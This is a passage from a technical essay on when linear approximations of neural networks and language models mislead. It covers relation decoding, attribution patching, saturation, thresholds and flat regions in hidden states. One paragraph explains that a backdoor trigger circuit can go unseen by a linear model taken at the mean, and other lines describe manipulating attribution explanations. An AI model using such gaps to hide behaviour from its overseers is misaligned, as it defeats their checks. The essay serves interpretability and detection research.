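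Hernandez and colleagues attribute the shortfall to layer normalisation, which removes differences in scale, so a Jacobian can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. The correction varies. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, needed β = 7 for GPT-J on a different set of relations. With β above 1, the map is a slope taken from the network and multiplied by a number tuned to predict well over larger distances, so it is no longer a Taylor expansion, even an averaged one.

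### Editing a fact through the map

A map could predict the model's answers without describing how the model arrives at them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore ran it backwards to change an answer. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final state o′ that the model produces for Cat Stevens, a guitarist, and computed the change in the subject's state that should lead there:

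Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the directions in which W responds most strongly. An exact inverse would greatly amplify the directions in which W barely responds, which are mostly noise. The remaining layers were then run on s + Δs instead of s.

After the edit, the model gave the intended new answer 81 percent of the time, averaged over relations. For the relations examined layer by layer, the edit worked about as well as inserting Cat Stevens's own hidden state, which is the best result one could hope for. Inserting the final state for "guitar" at the position of the name didn't have the same effect, so the edit does more than write the answer into the subject.

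The test is good evidence that the model uses the map's directions, but weaker evidence that the map is accurate. For almost every relation, edits succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answers. An edit only has to make the new object the top token, and Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and number of directions that made edits work best. They also left β out of the inverse, which made each edit 2.25 times larger than the adjusted map implies.

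### What the maps contain

The maps are less specific than their names suggest. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait were partly interchangeable. The maps for a country's capital and a food's country of origin were also partly interchangeable when run towards the country, because both then extract a country. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, since "biggest" often starts with the same token as "big".

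This overlap makes the maps easy to compress. Forty-seven separate matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a shared structure with fewer than a million parameters that reproduced the training facts better than the Jacobian maps did. They trained it on the correct answers rather than taking slopes from the network, so the comparison is better evidence of how little information the task requires than of how good Jacobians are. On held-out facts from a larger set of 79 relations, the shared structure scored 42 percent, compared with 30 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

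For some relations, the linear model works almost as well without its constant term. Xia and Kalita tested Ws, the averaged Jacobian times the subject's state, on pairs of related words. For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, Ws alone matched GPT-J's answer 90 percent of the time, and adding the constant raised this to 95 percent. For other relations, including word meanings and general knowledge, it matched 40 percent of the time without the constant and 61 percent with it.

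The difference was larger still in Llama-7B for objects and their colours, where Ws scored 19 percent and the full map 70 percent. Adding a constant vector to s, with no matrix, scored 45 percent. Much of the full map's success on colours therefore comes from a shift that is the same for all objects, so high faithfulness isn't necessarily due to the slopes.

Training data also affects which relations have good maps. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the text used to train three models. A relation's average count correlated with the success of edits at 0.82, more strongly than counts for subjects or objects alone. Edits typically succeeded more than 90 percent of the time once pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times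 for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The same pattern held for versions of the OLMo models saved early in training, so success depended on how often the facts had appeared in the training text rather than on how long the model had trained overall.

Merullo and colleagues also built maps from examples that the models got wrong, and these worked as well as maps built from examples the models got right. This makes sense if a map mainly captures a general step, such as going from a person to a type of instrument.

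### Linearity and made-up answers

A general step of this kind could also lead a model to produce a made-up answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about subjects that don't exist, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. They wrote 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The right response is to decline, so they counted any definite answer as a hallucination.

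To measure linearity, they fitted an affine map to real facts by regression, with a penalty on large coefficients, and tested it on held-out facts. They scored the map by how much closer in direction its prediction was to the true object's state than the subject's state was. This score differs from faithfulness, but the two had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across relations.

The more linear a relation was, the more often the models made up an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For the highly linear relation between landmarks and countries, one model placed Tedoso Hall in the United States. When models were wrong about real subjects, their answers for more linear relations were more often real things of the right type, such as an actual company, and less often invented names.

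A possible explanation is that the shared map produces a plausible object for any subject, known or not, which makes it harder for the model to detect that it lacks the fact. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they show only a correlation. Relations with few possible answers are easier to guess and may also be easier to fit with a linear map. Their checks suggest that the small number of answers isn't the whole explanation, but they didn't intervene on the map to test whether hallucinations changed.

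### Predicting linearity without the relation

These studies treat linearity as a property of the relation, but Rohweder and colleagues argue that it depends largely on the subject's hidden state. If a model's state for "France" already makes "Paris" prominent before the prompt mentions capitals, a linear map should extract it easily.

To test this, they adapted the Jacobian lens to one type of subject at a time. For countries, they used prompts of the form "France is known for", which name no particular relation, and took Jacobians from the subject's hidden state to the final state. For each country they then computed

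mean of [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

where the sᵢ are the states of other countries. This is the tangent models' average prediction with the constant left out. They ranked the whole vocabulary by the result and recorded the position of the answer that the model gives when someone does ask for the capital. A relation's score was based on the median rank over its subjects.

Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map. Faithfulness ranged from 7.5 percent for people's fathers to 87.5 percent for capitals. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out, and it rose slightly after controlling for the number of subjects per answer and how common the answer's token was. The number of training documents that mention both subject and object had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness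 in the same model.

The correlation was weaker in six other models, ranging from 0.43 for GPT-J to 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's state directly, without any Jacobian, predicted faithfulness better than the new lens did (0.79 against 0.66). This result still supports the idea that the subject's state matters, but not this particular way of reading it. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects on which they measured faithfulness, which may make the maps look better than they are.

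The relation still affects how faithful the map is when the number of possible answers is very small or very large. The map for the gender of a name was more faithful than predicted from the lens, probably because there are only two possible answers. The maps for parents and chief executives, which have hundreds of possible answers and almost no repeats, were less faithful than predicted.

The score also doesn't work well for individual facts. Within a relation, the lens's rank for a fact and the map's rank had a median correlation of only 0.24. Part of the problem is that all researchers in this area score only the first token. When asked where 91 people had studied, OLMo answered "University" for 54 of them, and a map can match that answer without using any information about the person. Names can also be ambiguous. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens ranked "Jewish" and "Israel" highly,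 which Rohweder and colleagues attribute to a Brazilian rabbi with the same surname.

Another experiment combined the constant from one relation's map with the subject part from another's, using the capital and largest-city relations and 22 countries whose capital isn't the largest city. The capital map gave the correct capital for 12 countries. Replacing its subject part with the one from the largest-city map also gave 12 correct capitals, while the constant alone gave none. For these relations, the constant seems to determine which question is answered, while the subject part supplies information that can be used for several questions. This fits the overlap that Christ and colleagues found.

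An expansion point can hide a property that the subject shares with the reference subjects. Rohweder and colleagues applied the lens to 61 French speakers and looked for the token "French". Its median rank was 47 when none of the eight reference people spoke French, but 665 when all eight did, because subtracting their states removed what they had in common with the subject. Without the subtraction, "French" stayed at rank 55 with the French-speaking references. A tangent model at the mean keeps such shared information in its constant f(μ), so it doesn't appear in the contributions of the displacements.

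### Replacing MLP layers with linear maps

Factual recall tests a linear model on a narrow set of prompts. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, instead tried a single linear map for one MLP sublayer on all text. He ran each model on 10,000 Wikipedia tokens, recorded the sublayer's inputs and outputs, and fitted a regression with a small penalty on large coefficients. The result is close to the least-squares fit, so a tangent model at the mean would have at least as large a squared error on the same tokens, apart from the small effect of the penalty.

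He then replaced the sublayer with the map, left the rest of the model unchanged and measured perplexity on new text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so lower is better. The table shows the increase from replacing one layer at a time, for the layers he tested with the smallest and largest increases.

| Model | Parameters | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
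|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 8: +1.6% | 23: +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 5: +0.4% | 31: +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | 5: +8.6% | 2: +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | 12: +3.1% | 6: +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 6: +7.4% | 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 10: +1.9% | 0: +513.2% |

In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 with a linear layer raised perplexity slightly, mostly by less than 3.5 percent. Replacing some layers of the Pythia models raised it more, and in the largest one a linear first layer made perplexity about six times as high. The smallest increases for any layer in two Pythia models were 7.4 and 8.6 percent, although Balogh writes that every model has middle layers with increases below 4 percent.

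If replacing an MLP sublayer with a linear model raises perplexity only slightly, the sublayer may be nearly linear on ordinary text, or its nonlinear part may not matter much to the final prediction. Perplexity can't distinguish between these explanations. The second is possible because an MLP adds its output to a hidden state that already contains the contributions of all earlier layers, so the model can still predict well despite some error in any one contribution.

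Balogh also trained a simple classifier to choose between the linear map and the original MLP for each token. In GPT-2, it sent 25 to 56 percent of tokens through the map and reduced performance by less than 1 percent. The classifier was only slightly better than chance at identifying the tokens that needed the MLP, but it could still save computation because the choice made almost no difference for most tokens.

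Knowing the token didn't help predict when the MLP was necessary. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the MLP in one layer of GPT-2 Medium, then looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that reappeared, only 47 still seemed to need it, and for 40 the linear map now did better than the MLP. Whether a linear model works therefore depends on the context, and an analyst can't predict it from a list of tokens.

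Linear layers didn't help in one comparison on GPT-2 Medium, though the study claims they can improve a model. Perplexity fell by 10.2 percent after four layers were replaced and the model was trained further, but by 14.8 percent after the same kind of training without any replacement. A more elaborate version with the classifier reached a 17.3 percent reduction. These results come from one author's preprint on small, fairly old models, and he never replaced all the MLPs at once.

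### A small network with many exact linear models

ReLU networks allow a stricter test, because each activation pattern has its own exact linear model. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, contains networks small enough to study this way. One family consists of recurrent networks, which take in one number at a time and update a hidden state at each step:

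hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

After the last number, an output matrix W_oh turns the hidden state into one logit per position. The task is to identify the position of the second-largest number. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero.

The mean is a particularly bad expansion point for these networks. They have no constant terms, so every unit's sum is exactly zero at the mean, where all the inputs are zero. Doubling every input doubles every sum, so the activation pattern depends only on the input's direction from the mean. Each region is a wedge with its tip at μ, so the mean lies on the boundary of every region.

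The smallest network has two units, two inputs and 10 parameters. ARC worked out the network's linear model in each of six wedges. In every wedge, the difference between the two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ with positive coefficients, but the coefficients differ between wedges. In the two wedges where the answer depends on the balance between a₀ and a₁, they agree to about one part in 2,000, which accounts for the network's error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000.

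ARC also built an error-free version by hand, using only weights of 1 and −1. Its equations simplify to logits of x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁ for every input. The network is exactly linear even though its units switch on and off, because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z. Automatic differentiation at the mean would still return a Jacobian of zeros.

With three or more inputs, a single linear model that treats all positions alike cannot pick out the second-largest number, because it gives the highest logit to either the largest or the smallest. A network with 16 units, ten inputs and 432 parameters gets 95.3 percent right, so it must combine many linear models.

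In comments on ARC's post, Martin Keane made the larger network tractable by looking at subsets of inputs. He set all but the two largest numbers to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100 percent. For a given pair of positions, the set of active units at each step changed little between inputs. Each ReLU step then amounts to multiplying by W_hh and zeroing the inactive units' entries, and multiplying these steps together gives one matrix for the rest of the sequence.

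Each combination of position pair and order of arrival has its own matrix, for up to 90 in all. The matrices also have simple effects on the output. Three directions accounted for 94 to 98 percent of the variation in the logits when the largest number came first, and one direction accounted for 87 to 93 percent when it came second.

This describes the network well on simplified inputs, but it leaves out the eight smaller numbers in a real input. It also doesn't meet ARC's own standard for an explanation, which is to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights. Listing every linear model doesn't scale, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. For larger networks, the approach depends on finding groups of inputs that share a pattern, or nearly do.

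### Are deep networks almost linear?

Some interpretability work supports the much stronger claim that deep networks are almost entirely linear inside. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in hidden states, and adding a vector to a hidden state can predictably change a model's behaviour. In image generators, moving in a straight line through the hidden space can add sunglasses to a face. People also merge separately trained versions of a model by averaging their weights. One proposed reason for this linearity is that gradient descent finds linear solutions more easily than strongly nonlinear ones.

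Much of this evidence concerns other kinds of linearity. Merging models by averaging their weights relies on linearity in the weights, not in the input. A linear classifier shows that a concept corresponds to a direction in one layer, but later layers may still process that direction nonlinearly. The evidence also has a selection effect, because researchers who search with linear tools will find linear structure and miss the rest.

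Another argument for linearity is that a transformer's late hidden state is a sum of contributions from earlier layers, known as the residual stream. John Hewitt rejects this argument in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Adding a vector v to the state at one layer doesn't simply change later states by v, because every later sublayer receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly. The later states are still sums, but their terms have changed. Hewitt points out that even a network without residual connections is "linear" in this trivial sense, since its state is a weighted sum of layer outputs, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the others.

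Hewitt's argument shows that additive updates don't guarantee a linear response, but not that the response is far from linear in practice. He explicitly leaves aside whether concepts correspond to directions. He thinks residual connections may make it easier for a network to learn functions that respond well to added vectors, but that experiments have to show whether each linear method works.

The experiments support near-linearity for particular parts of a network on particular inputs. A single linear map can replace each of many middle MLPs in GPT-2 with little loss in performance. For capitals or superlatives, one linear map per relation, with its slope adjusted, can often replace most of GPT-J's layers. But the same method fails for chief executives, even though GPT-J can name them correctly, and making the first layer linear severely degrades Pythia-2.8B's performance.

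## How the linear model misleads, and the signs of each failure

A linear model that obviously fails, like the maps for chief executives, does little harm because nobody relies on it. A linear model is dangerous when its coefficients look reasonable but are wrong. A better expansion point fixes some of these failures, but no linear model can avoid the others.

### Saturation

At a logit of 6, the probability is 0.9975 and the slope of the sigmoid is 0.9975 · 0.0025, or about 0.0025. If a change in the input lowers the logit to 0, the tangent model predicts that the probability will fall by 6 · 0.0025 = 0.015, but it falls by 0.50. Someone reading the coefficients would conclude that the features behind the logit hardly matter, although the network's answer depends heavily on them.

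The slope is still correct for small changes. Lowering the logit by 0.1 reduces the probability by 0.00026, and the tangent model predicts 0.00025.

It helps to linearise the logit instead of the probability. Moving the expansion point doesn't solve the problem, because a tangent model built at a logit of 0, where the slope is 0.25, predicts a probability of 2.0 at a logit of 6. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes cases in which the slope of the probability makes an input appear to have no effect, while the slope of the logit can have any size. In tests on image classifiers with planted backdoors, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods located the relevant pixels better from logits than from probabilities.

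When the output is saturated, it is near one end of its range at μ and its slopes are close to zero for every feature. Saturation is harder to notice inside a network, where each attention head has its own softmax.

### Attribution patching

Interpretability researchers use activation patching to measure directly which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. They run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, and record how much the output changes. Each component needs its own run, and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

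Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient at each activation by the difference between the two prompts' activations. This is a tangent model expanded around a real activation, so its errors can't be blamed on an artificial mean. Researchers can measure those errors exactly by running activation patching on the same components.

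*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that saturated attention causes many of the errors. A head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. If one score exceeds its only rival by 6, its position gets a weight of 0.9975. The gradient through the softmax is then small, so the linear model predicts that changing the query or key would have little effect. A head that reliably attends to the right position can therefore look unimportant. In Pythia-12B, many of the important components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose replacement substantially changed the attention weights.

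Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after each replacement and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Like linearising the logit, it works because the linear approximation starts after the saturated step.

Kramár and colleagues also describe errors caused by cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the linear model overestimates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value, and the component appears to have almost no effect.

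They reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. An estimate that grows sharply when one layer is blocked is a sign of cancellation. As evidence that cancellation causes these errors, they compare the direct and total effects of the components with the three worst errors that the method fixed. For two of the components, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had a different cause.

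### Curvature further down the network

The linear estimate of a component's effect can also be badly wrong when the component feeds into a nearly linear step, because later layers may be nonlinear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits the error into the same second-order term as before, ½δᵀHδ, and a remainder. Here δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation, through all later layers. The curvature of the component's own activation function (the local curvature) cannot replace H. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, and corrections based on the local curvature produced errors above 750 percent.

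Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate as a warning sign:

R = |½δᵀHδ| / |∇f · δ|

When R is close to or above 1, curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. In the sigmoid example, the first-order fall is 0.015 and the second-order term adds 0.044, so R is about 3. The linear estimate is indeed unreliable here, but adding the second-order term raises the predicted fall only to 0.059, while the true fall is 0.50. Splitting the change into five steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at each one gives 0.488.

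The same pattern appears in language models. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the indirect-object task, the model must identify which of two named people receives something.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | In five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
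| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M the replacement was so large that the second-order term overshot and doubled the error. On factual tasks, even five steps hardly helped. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope along the path between the two activations, did no better on these tasks in the smaller models where Zhang and Wang had enough compute to run it. It should converge to the exact effect with enough steps, so the network's response may change too abruptly for a few steps to capture.

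Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2, already known for detecting repeated words, by a factor of 4.4. The head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its R was 1.32, and adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

R produces many false alarms when used to detect inaccurate estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 detected 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those had estimates that were wrong by that much.

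Measuring some effects exactly may be more useful than computing curvature. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that in GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of attribution patching's total error, many errors on the same prompt had the same sign, and a component's error tended to recur on other prompts of the same task. They therefore measured a small sample of components by activation patching and added the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

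The gain was bigger for average effects over many prompts. On factual completion, where the second-order term had helped little, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error of these averages by 75 to 79 percent. The two results come from different models and measures, so they aren't directly comparable. The correction leaves the slopes unchanged and acts like a better intercept. It works only for a task on which someone has already measured the errors.

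Attribution patching can be accurate for one model and inaccurate for another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that directional perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any type, but their measured effect was negative. For the other perturbations, it increasingly underestimated effects in later layers.

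### Interaction

Suppose a network computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The mean is (0, 0). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, so both are zero at the mean. The tangent model therefore predicts 0 for every input, although the network's output is always −1 or 1.

The other linear models do no better. The slopes also average zero over the data. The two inputs together determine the output completely, but neither is correlated with it on its own, so the least-squares fit is flat and explains none of the variance.

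The tangent model at a real data point, (1, 1), is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct at three of the four possible points. It correctly predicts the effect of changing either input alone but fails when both change, giving −3 instead of 1 at (−1, −1). That one error raises its mean squared error to 4, compared with 1 for always predicting 0.

Several routine checks miss this failure. The network's average output equals its output at the mean, so the linear model's average error is zero. The diagonal of the Hessian is also zero, so changing one input at a time from the mean does not reveal the failure. It shows only when two inputs change together. From the mean, raising x₁ or x₂ alone by 1 has no effect, but raising both by 1 raises the output by 1.

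No single linear model can represent an interaction, but separate linear models for different groups of inputs sometimes can. The inputs with x₂ = 1 have mean (0, 1), and the tangent model at that point is x₁, which is exact for that group. For x₂ = −1, the tangent model is −x₁, which is also exact. An analyst who suspects that one feature reverses the effect of another can therefore linearise around a separate mean for each value of the reversing feature, or add the product of the two features as an extra input.

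Attention scores contain products of this kind. Changing one token's hidden state changes both its query and its key, as noted in a reply in a discussion of *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025). The token's score with an earlier token responds linearly because only the query changes, but its score with itself is a product of two changing quantities. If the query and key both equal a single number z, that score is z², which has zero slope at z = 0 and equals 4 at z = 2.

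Interactions also appear between whole concepts, although the measured effect is small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, took directions in the hidden state that represent concepts such as wealth and gender. They rotated an early hidden state towards one direction, or towards a mixture of two, until the state near the end of the model had changed by a set amount. If only the size of the rotation mattered, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions would need the same rotation as either alone. Across six language models, the curve they fitted had an exponent of about 2.3, where 2 would mean that only size matters. For an equal mixture, this corresponds to a rotation about 5 percent larger. Random directions gave an exponent of about 2, so the effect seems specific to directions that represent concepts.

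Because components also interact, a ranking of their individual effects, even if exact, doesn't determine what happens when someone switches off several at once. If a researcher patches components i and j together, the second-order effect includes the term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which appears in neither component's own estimate. Zhang and Wang correct only individual effects, so their correction leaves this term out.

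### Thresholds

The function max(0, x − 1) and all its derivatives are 0 at x = 0, so a Taylor expansion of any order around that point predicts 0 everywhere. The function's actual value at x = 3 is 2.

This is worse than saturation because there is no curvature here to show the problem, as there was with the sigmoid. The check in the earlier section on error growth, which compares the network at μ + hδ, μ and μ − hδ, gives exactly zero for small h, so an analyst could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the tangent model is safe. With δ = 3 and a full step (h = 1), the check gives 2, but the analyst needs an input beyond the threshold to try it.

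A fitted line can detect a threshold that inputs often exceed, but not one they rarely exceed. If x has a standard normal distribution, 16 percent of inputs exceed 1, and the least-squares line explains 37 percent of the variance in the output. With the threshold at 3, only about 1 input in 740 exceeds it, and the line explains less than 1 percent. Expanding at x = 3 in the original example gives x − 1, which is exact above the threshold and wrong below it. A better expansion point therefore helps only if you already know where the behaviour starts, and no single linear model is accurate on both sides of the threshold.

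Backdoors work similarly, since a particular trigger in the input sets off behaviour that is otherwise absent. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies the circuit behind a language-switching trigger in Gaperon, a 32-layer language model. The study doesn't linearise the model around a mean. But if the texts behind an average hidden state contain no trigger, the average doesn't reflect the circuit's active state, and the slopes there could easily fail to show it. Including a few triggered texts would barely move the mean. An analyst therefore can't use a linear model at the mean as evidence that a network has no hidden behaviour.

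### Flat regions in language models

Thresholds also occur without backdoors. Ordinary hidden states in language models often lie in regions where small changes have little effect, with abrupt changes between regions. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early hidden states of GPT-2 small in random directions. When they started from a real state, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas predictions from a random state changed right away. They caution that there may be a trivial explanation, such as the model behaving oddly on unfamiliar states.

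*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) interpolates linearly between the hidden states of two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed near either end of the line and jumped in the middle. Between similar prompts, such as one with a cloud of "mist" and one with a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

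The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to the 7 billion parameters tested, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B using a different method.

These regions are much larger than those in which a ReLU network is exactly affine. Crossing one sharp boundary switched hundreds or thousands of units on or off, so most individual switches had little effect on the output. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the flat regions to the MLP sublayers. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the flat regions, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The MLPs' Jacobians were small inside the regions and spiked at the boundaries, and each further layer made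 the contrast stronger.

A tangent model built inside a flat region is accurate for nearby states but predicts too little change for states beyond the boundary. This could explain why the slopes for countries and capitals were 4.2 times too small. A tangent model built on the boundary predicts too much change almost everywhere. The sign is a large gap between the slope and the effect of swapping in a whole hidden state from a different prompt. A better expansion point corrects the error for prompts in one region, but no linear model reproduces the jump at the boundary.

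In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) showed that crossing a boundary can change what a model does. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue, and moved the hidden state at the first token of its answer into a neighbouring flat region associated with refusals. The model then refused to answer.

They also tested whether the boundaries help predict the right size of a change. Adding a fixed vector to hidden states can make a model continue English text in Chinese. On text unlike the data used for tuning, the fixed vector gave non-Chinese tokens 18.7 percent of the time. Tuning the vector's length cut this to 8.2 percent. Choosing a length for each token, so that the state landed in the middle of the next flat region, cut it to 6.6 percent. Most of the benefit came from getting the average length right, but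 the further gain suggests that the location of the regions matters too.

### A mean unlike any real input

Suppose a feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and half the examples have it. The functions x and x¹⁰ agree at both values, so they fit the training data equally well. But at the mean, 0.5, their slopes are 1 and about 0.02. The tangent model's coefficient therefore depends on how the network behaves between 0 and 1, which the training data doesn't constrain.

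For a categorical feature, the solution is to compare the outputs for the categories themselves. Changing the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 in both cases. The lecture slides *Marginal Effects* recommend this kind of difference for categorical features, and also for models with steps or flat parts, where a derivative can mislead. For an image classifier, the linear model can be expanded around a real photograph instead of the average one, but it then describes the network only near that photograph. A mean that falls between two clusters has the same weakness as the average photograph.

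Average hidden states raise a similar concern, because a state can match the statistics of real states without behaving like one. Finlayson and colleagues generated synthetic states with the same mean and covariance as real ones. On paths between two real states, they usually found a ridge where the network stretched distances, but pairs of synthetic states generally shared one flat region. Ridge height alone distinguished real from synthetic pairs well in all the models tested. Synthetic states also tended to shrink in many layers, whereas real states usually grow. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found no flat regions around states built from sparse-autoencoder directions.

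These experiments didn't expand a network around the average state, so they don't show how wrong the slopes there would be. They do suggest a warning sign that the network processes the average state as atypical, which is that later layers shrink it while enlarging nearly every real state.

Averaging hidden states can also distort the linear model's slopes, because the average is shorter than a typical state. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.71, and a hundred mutually perpendicular ones have an average of length 0.1. If the next step divides the state by its length, the slope in directions perpendicular to the state is inversely proportional to that length, so it is ten times too large at the average of the hundred vectors. Real hidden states share a common component, so their average shrinks less. Rescaling the average to the typical length of a real state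 removes this error, though it doesn't make the state realistic in other respects.

Changing hidden states while ignoring how real ones are arranged carries the same risk. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that changes which follow the arrangement of real states alter behaviour smoothly, while other changes can produce states that match no natural behaviour. Its evidence comes from simple concepts in template-based text.

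### Slopes that training leaves free

A realistic expansion point doesn't guarantee that training determines every slope. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. The functions x₁, x₂ and 100x₁ − 99x₂ then give the same output for every example, and the mean is a realistic input. Their slopes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99). Training determines only the effect of changing both features by the same amount, which is 1 for all three functions.

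*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) states the general result that if the data lie on a smooth surface within the input space, a function on that surface can be extended to the whole space with any slopes at right angles to it. Someone could therefore retrain a model to change those slopes at will while keeping its predictions on real data. The defence is to interpret only the slopes along directions in which real inputs vary. Large coefficients of opposite sign on strongly correlated features suggest that the slopes in other directions may be arbitrary.

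Wherever the data lie, adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. For example, with two classes, the logits (x₁, 0) and (x₁ + 7x₂, 7x₂) define the same classifier, but the second pair gives x₂ a coefficient of 7 for both classes, even though x₂ never affects the decision.

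*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this with VGG19, a standard image network. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while those computed from the probabilities were unchanged. Changing the expansion point does not help, because the added function can be present everywhere. Linearising the difference between two logits avoids both this problem and the saturation of probabilities.

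Finally, the slope can change sharply even where the output barely changes. The function 0.01 · sin(100x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope is 1 at x = 0 and about −1 at x = 0.031. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) exploits this in image classifiers, using almost imperceptible changes to an image to turn its explanation map into any chosen picture while the class probabilities stay nearly the same. The paper's bound on how much the map can change is proportional to the curvature of the network's output surface and to the distance between the original and altered images.

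A tangent model at the mean has the same weakness if its coefficients change when the mean moves slightly, for example when the analyst leaves out a few training examples. Averaging the slopes over many slightly altered copies of the mean helps, as it did for the noisy Jacobians of the climate networks. In the sine example, the average slope is close to zero, which correctly describes how little the output changes over any larger distance. Switching to another single point doesn't help, because that point is just as arbitrary.

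## Testing the linear model before relying on it

Many of the failures in the previous section cannot be detected from the coefficients alone. To find them, an analyst has to run the network and the linear model on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Overall accuracy is a sensible first check, because there is little point in checking individual coefficients if a constant would predict the network's output as well as the linear model does.

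### Compare the models on new inputs

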